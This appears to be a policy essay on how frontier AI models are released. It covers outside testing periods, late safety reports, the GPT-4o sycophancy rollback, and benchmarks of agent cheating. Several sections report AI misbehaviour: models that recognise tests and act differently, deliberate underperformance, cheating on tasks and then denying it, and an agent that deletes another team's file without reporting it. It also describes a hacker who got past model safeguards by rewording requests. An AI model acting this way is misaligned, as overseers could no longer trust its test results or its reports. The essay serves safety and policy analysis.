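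Supporters can reply that an American approval law wouldn't bind Z.ai either, and that restraint sometimes spreads without a law. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and held back the weights for two weeks of testing. This staged release was brief, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model afterward.

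Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle". Uren describes a low-skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using two older models on general sale. The models flagged only ten breaches of their usage rules in more than 1,000 sessions, and the hacker got around each flag by claiming to have permission and rewording the request. Withholding the strongest model does not prevent attacks that use older ones. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models in July, safeguards in American models blocked its requests, so it used an earlier Z.ai model instead.

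Uren is probably right about the long run, but a delay of a few months can still help. Mozilla's 271 repairs are more useful if they reach users before attackers have a similar model. The delay helped much less for maintainers who had not yet received their reports.

### Who gets early access

Limited release also favors the organizations the developer picks. The Council on Foreign Relations called Glasswing an "elite and limited commercial consortium" and noted that it left out OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made the same complaint when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. Early access can make the internet safer, but it can also give partners a commercial advantage. Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, while competing banks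 outside the program did not have access to the model.

Anthropic did widen access. In June it announced an expansion to around 200 organizations in more than 15 countries, each required to meet its security requirements (9to5Mac, 2026). In October it merged Glasswing with another program into three levels of access (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The price also fell, from $25 per million units of input text for Mythos Preview to $8 for Mythos 5.2.

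Any staged release leaves someone out, and a government that chose the partners would also face lobbying. The first-day leak is a fair reason to start small. But Anthropic chose who could join, what they paid and how quickly the program grew, and organizations it turned down had no right of appeal.

### When a developer changes its mind

A developer can also drop its caution whenever it likes. On May 22, Anthropic said that nobody had adequate safeguards for models like Mythos Preview and that it hoped to release such models once it had developed those safeguards. By June it was selling its first such model to the public, Fable 5 (the one the government suspended over a jailbreak), with safeguards that blocked or limited risky uses. Anthropic had always planned a general release, so it did not break its word, but it alone set the condition for release and decided within weeks that it had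 met that condition.

The wider record of voluntary promises is mixed. In 2025, Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how far they had kept their AI commitments to the White House, and the average was 53%, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the study.

Supporters of developer control see the freedom to change course as an advantage. OpenAI could pause its internal model as soon as staff noticed trouble, and Anthropic could shorten its disclosure deadline when the old one no longer made sense. A legislature might have needed a year to make either change. A law could keep much of that flexibility by letting developers write their own conditions for release and requiring an outsider to confirm that those conditions have been met. But this would give developers a reason to write easy conditions, as California's law already does.

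## Whether developers release systems before testing is finished

Anyone who would let developers choose their own release dates has to assume that developers test their systems properly first. The public record shows that developers sometimes release a model before outside testers have finished testing it. It is much harder to learn whether developers finish their own tests, because most public information about those tests comes from unnamed employees and lawsuits.

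No standard lists the tests that a general-purpose model needs, so "finished" can only mean that the developer and its chosen testers completed the tests they had planned or promised. The strongest evidence is documents that developers and testers publish under their own names. Sworn testimony is weaker because witnesses misremember and take sides, though they can be punished for lying. Press reports often depend on anonymous sources, and an allegation in a lawsuit is only one side's claim until a court rules on it. Nearly all the evidence concerns general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

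### How long outside testers get

Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing periods that developers and testers have disclosed. Chen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results, which are mostly quotations from published reports. The table shows a selection of these periods and adds a newer model from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Of the testers, METR measures how well models work on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, and SecureBio tests for biological dangers.

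| Model | Release | Tester | Disclosed period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Outside experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before release; length of access not stated |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release (inferred) |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or 3 weeks (METR) |
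| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These figures come from documents, the best grade of evidence, but they are hard to compare. Chen warns that developers often disclose no period, so the listed models may not be typical. A tester that gets access a week before launch may not spend the whole week testing. The version it tests can also differ from the released one, as when METR had a week with an earlier version of GPT-4.5. None of the figures covers the developer's own tests.

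The table covers different testers doing different jobs, so the apparent drop in testing time from months at the top to days at the bottom is not a like-for-like comparison. METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days with o1-preview to three weeks with GPT-5, then fell to two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days over about ten weeks.

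The European Union's voluntary code of practice treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks, and most recent testing periods were shorter. Among recent models, only GPT-5 came close. METR received it four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks testing it.

Short testing periods limited what Apollo could conclude about two models. Apollo received its first version of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time. In three days of testing GPT-6 Astra, Apollo found little misbehavior, but the model often wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. Because of these remarks and the limited time, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about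 the model's alignment.

GPT-5.5 is a clearer case of a release before testing was finished. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, experts at the UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that got past the model's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red-teamers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards, so OpenAI released the model before the institute could confirm that the fix worked.

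Sometimes an outside tester gets no access before release. Anthropic did not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, though it had let the institute test Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The reason may be that Anthropic had paused some outside hacking tests after a security failure during one of them. Outside testers cannot always complete their evaluations after release either. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent testers who could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts and passed others to a weaker model.

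### The week of tests on GPT-4o

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 was the first big test of its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. In a Washington Post investigation that July, reprinted in the Sun Journal, three unnamed people familiar with the matter said that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the evaluations to meet a date set by the company's leaders, and that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the evaluations began. Testers then fitted them into one week.

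This is a press report, but OpenAI confirmed much of it. A member of its preparedness team acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "just not the best way to do it", but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and had booked human evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with senior executives that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the results were alarming. OpenAI's spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and promised more time for testing in future.

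The episode shows that OpenAI's leaders chose the release date first and the testers had to work around it, not that the company skipped the tests. The fallback was a sensible precaution, but it helped only if a week was long enough for alarming results to appear and for someone to understand them. OpenAI had warned its safety advisers that they would have limited time to analyze the results.

The single week of testing alleged in the lawsuits over GPT-4o covered only the tests for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a longer effort, in which more than 100 outside red-teamers worked in four phases from early March to late June. Outside testing therefore continued for about six weeks after launch. Some of the later work concerned the voice mode, which OpenAI had held back from the launch, so it was partly preparation for a later stage of release. OpenAI published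 the card, its full account of the model, in August, when red-teaming of the API was still under way. By then, many people had already been using the model during the almost three months since launch.

### The 2025 report of shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing new models from months to days. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) attributes the report to eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one called the change "reckless". Testers had discovered some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months of testing.

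The story has eight sources, which is a lot for a story of this kind, but the public can check it only against the disclosed testing periods, and these support only part of it. METR had at least 15 days with o3, the model OpenAI was about to release when the story appeared. Other testers may well have had much less time. The figure of six months for GPT-4 is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, but the company has never said how long each expert had the model.

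### The safety board and Bing in India

The best-attested case of a company skipping a review is small. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India before a safety board had reviewed the release, as it was supposed to. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it to The New York Times in June 2024, adding that the board had approved the tests afterward. The confirmation is stronger evidence than most testimony because it went against Microsoft's own interest.

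The episode came up again in May 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to trial. The deployment in India was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly fire Altman in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

Jurors also heard a sworn deposition from the former director Tasha McCauley, who said Altman had wrongly claimed that OpenAI's lawyers saw no need for the internal safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, a later model. This incident was probably separate from the test in India, though some coverage of the trial treats them as one event. As a director, McCauley was well placed to know about the dispute, but she voted to fire Altman, so she isn't a neutral witness.

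The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony from David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer said that a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misrepresenting whether one was needed, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that this had happened, so his testimony about what boards should do is not evidence that Altman did either of these things.

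The trial did not settle the facts, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified for Musk that OpenAI had become more focused on products, but conceded that its approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

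### Late and thin reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, even though it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish safety reports for its most powerful new models. Google called the release experimental, although paying subscribers could use it. On April 2 the company told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google had still published nothing a week later. A short card appeared in mid-April.

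The model card's absence is documented, but it isn't evidence that Google hadn't finished testing. Google may have completed the tests and been slow to write them up. Outsiders can't tell the difference until the report is published. That is a good reason to require developers to publish a report by the day of release, as California now does for frontier models.

Even reports published on time can leave out a lot. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 later evaluations, most of them by outsiders. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content, uneven performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labor of data workers and moderators. A report scored 0 on a topic it omitted, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and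 3 for enough detail to interpret the result.

Developers' reports averaged 0.72 and outsiders' evaluations averaged 2.62. This comparison probably makes developers look somewhat worse than they are. The researchers found most of the outside evaluations by searching for studies of these topics, so few of them could score 0, while a developer scored 0 on every topic it left out.

The average score for developers' reports fell from 1.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 0.66 in the next quarter. The 2022 figure covers only four models and the 0.28 figure covers 22, so some of the fall may reflect which companies were releasing models. But reporting also declined within companies. Meta scored 3 on bias for three models released up to July 2023 and no more than 1 for each of the next four.

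Less reporting doesn't necessarily mean less testing. One developer told the researchers that companies avoid reporting environmental costs because they don't want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help the product or "if regulation forces us". Companies may therefore be withholding results or not running the tests at all, and the study can't show which. It also didn't measure how good the tests were, and it left out joint evaluations of dangers such as biological weapons, the main subject of most proposals for review.

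The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added new questions and several secretive companies between those years, so the drop overstates how much any one company changed.

In 2026 developers were still revising safety reports after release. OpenAI published Astra's system card on September 3, the day it announced the model. Six days later it added that the absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. On September 22 it corrected Astra's scores on a health test that it had set up wrongly. Publishing corrections is good practice, and few companies keep a public log of them, but anyone who had already used the original scores to choose Astra for medical questions had relied on wrong numbers.

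### Innocent reasons for a short test

In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tools had made testing faster and that its testers worked on nearly final models. The claim about speed is plausible. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran one scenario 10,000 times and a control version 20,000 times, which no team of human testers could have done in six months. For a fixed set of questions, a day of testing in 2026 can easily cover more than a month of testing did in 2023.

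Automation helps much less with deciding what questions to test. Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 because new experiments would take time to develop, and its 30,000 runs with Astra didn't make up for the short time available. Some tests, such as trials of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, also need people to spend weeks on a task.

A developer may also need fewer new tests when it has evidence from a similar model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 judges that model partly by comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model overall that Anthropic had already assessed. If the stronger model could not help someone build a new kind of weapon, the weaker one probably can't either. Similarly, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

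This reasoning works better for abilities than for behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model as less capable than the company's best, but its alignment risk as higher than that of earlier Sonnet models, though still very low. A minor update can behave worse than the version it replaces, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

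To separate efficiency from haste, outsiders would need to know:

- which tests the developer planned, and which it shortened or dropped
- when each test started and ended, and on which version of the model
- what the developer changed between that version and the released one
- when it chose the launch date, and whether any test result could have moved it

If testing periods are short because of automation, all the planned tests should be complete and testers should rarely complain about lack of time. If they are short because developers are rushing, dropped tests should be more common when the launch date was fixed early. Developers already have most of the records needed to check this, and publishing them would reveal little about how a model works.

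*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a way to make the dates hard to fake. A developer would file a hash of each new model with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so any later change to the weights would show. For a fixed number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, the developer could use the model only for safety testing. The proposal covers use inside the company. The same filing before a public release would show how long the developer had the final version and whether testers saw that version, but not whether anyone used the time well.

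### Whether competition shortens testing

Many people blame competition for short testing periods. One tester of o3 told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release the model faster because demand had grown, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that companies that can't keep their reporting promises are "clearly releasing models too quickly". These are opinions about motive, though the tester was close to the events. A lawsuit alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google.

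Documents provide less evidence that developers release systems before testing is finished. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI therefore expected that competition might affect its standards, but the clause is about safeguards rather than testing, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI used it to shorten a test.

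The disclosed testing periods show no obvious link to the timing of competing releases. Anthropic and OpenAI launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 within days of each other in February 2025, and METR had about a week with each, which looks like an effect of competition. But OpenAI gave METR four weeks with GPT-5 that summer, and released it two days after Anthropic launched Opus 4.1. So few periods have been disclosed that a real effect of competition could easily go undetected.

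Developers also sometimes delay a release even when rivals are close behind. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after concluding that the model's hacking ability might reach the company's "critical" threshold, and that it first gave the model to a limited set of organizations. Later that month, OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Smith's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026).

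Competition is therefore a plausible cause of shorter testing, but so far this is only an inference. There is better evidence that OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date before the tests for catastrophic risk began, and its own staff acknowledged that this put them under time pressure. A regulator could address this without proving why the company hurried, for example by requiring a minimum testing period that starts when the final version is ready.

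## Whether testing before release finds the harms that follow

A minimum testing period helps only if the tests can find the faults that people later run into. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 100 experts, calls the difference between test results and real behavior the "evaluation gap" and gives three reasons for it. First, many tests don't measure the ability they are meant to measure, since a model can often use a shortcut to pick the right answer on a multiple-choice exam. Second, good scores don't guarantee good behavior in use. When researchers tuned some models to sound warm, the models scored about as well as before on standard tests but became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Third, testers can't think of everything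 that users will try, and some safeguards failed when a user put a harmful request in the past tense.

### What a test can show

Testing works well for showing that a model has a dangerous ability. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, it has that ability, even if later attempts fail. Testing also works well for known faults, because the developer can rerun the prompts that caused them on every new version.

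Tests before release can show that a model has a serious fault, but they are much weaker evidence that it has none, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or too few of them. Some harms also can't appear in a single conversation. Measuring how six months of daily chatbot use affects a lonely person takes about six months, and Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research of this kind.

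Other effects show up only among very large numbers of users. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 490,000 people, showed signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused any of these crises. But a trial with 1,000 typical users would include, on average, fewer than one such person, so it would reveal almost nothing about how the chatbot responds to people in crisis.

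### How often testers miss a rare fault

Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears at random in one conversation in 100,000, and its developer tests 10,000 ordinary conversations. The chance that the developer never sees the fault is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. If it does see the fault, it probably sees it once and concludes that the fault is ten times more common than it is. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, the developer would need to test about 300,000 conversations.

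At least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. If this chatbot had that many users and each had one conversation a week, about 7,000 of them would encounter the fault in the first week, which matters a great deal if the fault is advice to stop taking their medicine.

Red-teamers can have a better chance than this because they choose their conversations deliberately. A tester who suspects a particular fault may find it within an hour, even if it rarely comes up in ordinary use, but still won't know how many users will encounter it. The chance of finding a fault that nobody suspects stays about the same.

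### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of testing involved a common fault, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users, and why its tests didn't stop the release.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the model toward responses that score well. The scores combine several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal,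 which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including those on behavior. In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

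The only warning came from the experienced staff who chat with each new OpenAI model before launch. Some of them said that this one "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good quantitative results more weight than their unease and released the model.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it on Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to the company's first statement on the episode, a copy of which is on Longterm Wiki. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signs had made it clear that the model was validating people's doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24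 hours.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured whether users liked the responses, and people tend to like flattery. The new training signal also favored flattery, so the flattery it produced scored well in the test. A government reviewer with the same results would probably have approved the update too, unless they had also read the testers' comments and given them more weight than OpenAI did.

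Still, testing for sycophancy was possible in 2025, and OpenAI added such a test to its launch process after the withdrawal. It also decided that behavior problems could block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. The failure therefore happened partly because of what OpenAI had chosen to measure, and an outside reviewer with a longer list of tests might have corrected that.

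Supporters of supervision after release can point out that OpenAI recognized the fault within three days of starting the rollout. But the flattery was obvious to ordinary users, and OpenAI could replace the model because it ran on the company's own computers. A fault that slowly harms a few vulnerable people would take much longer to notice.

### Forecasting behavior in real use

OpenAI has since tried to make its tests resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers compared the predicted rates with the rates after release. They analyzed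 about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

They also checked how well OpenAI's usual tests predict misbehavior. These tests use real prompts that caused trouble in the past, and OpenAI publishes the results in its system cards. For kinds of misbehavior that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the usual tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time. The usual tests have another purpose, to find out how a model handles difficult requests, but a regulator that read only the system card would have learned very little about which faults were about to become more common.

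The simulation made large errors too. One of the 20 faults was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the simulation's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model. The researchers trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, some of which they have since fixed.

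Even a perfect simulation could easily miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that one million simulated conversations probably wouldn't include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. People will also use a model with new abilities in ways that don't appear in conversations with its predecessor.

### Models that recognize tests

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Models have become good at distinguishing tests from real use. When Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work, it classified 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The tests were often recognizable by their format, for example when a prompt read like an exam question or asked for a file called "solution.py".

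*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found the same ability in 12 models from several developers. Given one record of a test and one of real use, the models rated the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of the three American companies in the study did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no such ability to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

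A model that can recognize a test may not act on that knowledge, and the evidence about behavior is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for moved its score substantially, in one direction if the explanation was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

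A small experiment on Anthropic's models, however, suggests that testing may miss some bad behavior. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports how often the models cheated on a task that gave them an easy way to do so. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

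*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) reports that telling models about the evaluation moved all three behaviors it studied in an apparently safer direction, but one of the three was deliberate underperformance. A model that hides its abilities looks safer in a test of dangerous abilities, even though reviewers want the test to reveal them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which the effects differed in size and direction between models. It also cites a 2026 study of open models that found small effects at most.

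Models can behave better or worse in tests than in real use, so a reviewer can't correct for the difference just by demanding better scores. Sometimes the developer decides not to rely on the results. Anthropic said it withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail and worse because the model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real emergency (quoted in Willison, 2025).

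Anthropic now reports how often recognizing a test affects a model's choices. This happened in 43% of the records from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). But cheema complains that the system card gives little idea of whether those choices became better or worse. A regulator could reasonably ask developers to measure this by running the same test with and without the clues that reveal it is a test.

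Models are also becoming harder to monitor, and the UK's AI Security Institute has warned that monitoring methods are improving too slowly to keep up, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

### Whether outsiders can measure immaturity

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public alternative, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes results on 17 benchmarks. They cover dangers such as help with chemical weapons and faults such as sycophancy. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself and runs newly released models on them.

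*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

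In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Customers can't predict the rate from the developer's name, because Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan therefore showed that an outsider can measure at least one kind of immaturity, unreliability in use, without the developer's internal records.

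A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose a model cheats only in one kind of situation, which arises in 5% of real tasks. Even if Gray Swan had picked its 25 scenarios at random from real work, the chance that none of them involved that situation would be 0.95^25, or about 28%. Running each scenario five times wouldn't help, because the repeats wouldn't add new situations. Averages also hide patterns. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%.

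Twenty-five short scenarios also leave out most of what people do with these models. They can't show how an agent behaves after weeks on the same project, or what happens when thousands of companies give the same agent access to their systems. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this makes it hard for anyone else to check whether the scenarios are realistic.

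How models rank can depend on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. On a benchmark that peralice is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. At first peralice thought the automated grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2, but on closer inspection found that the model had been lying about its solutions.

Estimates of how common cheating is also vary widely. Earlier audits of the hacking benchmark Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), which covered 22 models, found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs on hacking tasks when the prompt didn't forbid it. The studies used different models and counted cheating differently, so a regulator that set a limit of, say, 5% would first have to specify whose definition it meant. All five models that the UK's AI Security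 Institute (UK AISI) tested on hacking tasks cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). UK AISI treats its figures as minimum estimates because its automated monitor may miss some cheating.

Cheating also distorts tests of ability. In the study that Kouremetis describes, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A developer that didn't look for cheating would have thought its models were much better at hacking than they were.

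It is unclear how well cheating on small tasks predicts more serious misbehavior. A model that deletes a colleague's file to finish a chore may never do anything worse. But InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the same concern about Gray Swan's results. This evidence is a good reason to examine a model with a high cheating score more closely, but it doesn't justify relaxing about a model with a low one.

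### What tests have caught

The best evidence for testing before release comes from tests for dangerous abilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. The tests didn't prove that the models were dangerous, but it was sensible to treat the uncertain result as a reason for caution, because such tests can't prove that a danger is absent.

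Hacking tests have given clearer results. Fable 5 found and exploited software flaws in 88.4% of attempts, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* says Anthropic released the model with more safeguards because of this jump. Tests of the same ability led Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public and OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra. The UK institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change that model's safeguards.

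In all these cases the testers knew what they were looking for and searched hard for it. A 21-fold error in predicting how often a minor fault occurs doesn't weaken this evidence, since a test can forecast everyday misbehavior poorly and still show that a model can break into a network. Low scores on ability tests are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

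Tests have caught fewer behavioral faults before release, though they might have caught more. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. They did the audit after the release, so it is evidence that the method can find such a fault, not that OpenAI prevented one. Accidents during testing can also be informative. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 even though it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in hacking tests.

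Testers have also learned from faults that reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and millions of people used a model that flattered them. By 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, and Gray Swan had a sycophancy benchmark, on which Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0%. A reviewer today could ask any developer for a sycophancy score before release.

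## What early release has shown in cars and medicine

Regulators of cars and medicine have long decided when products are ready for use, and some of those products now run on AI. Their records include crashes per mile, recalls and safety warnings, data that hardly exist for chatbots. These records suggest that a system with known gaps can still prevent injuries if officials can quickly restrict it where it fails. They also suggest that officials make mistakes when they rush.

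### California's ladder of permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits driverless cars in steps. A company first tests with a safety driver, then with nobody at the wheel, and finally applies for a deployment permit to offer its cars to the public. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) still barred companies from deploying cars on public roads until the department had acted on their applications.

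Rules that California's DMV approved in April 2026 require a company to complete 50,000 miles at each testing step, or 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also submit a "structured safety case", a documented argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

The required 50,000 miles provide very little evidence of a car's safety. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have about 0.1 crashes over that distance. A car that crashed five times as often would still have about a 60% chance (*e*^−0.5) of finishing a step without a crash. The requirement therefore screens out only very bad cars, and the decision depends mostly on the safety case and the officials who read it.

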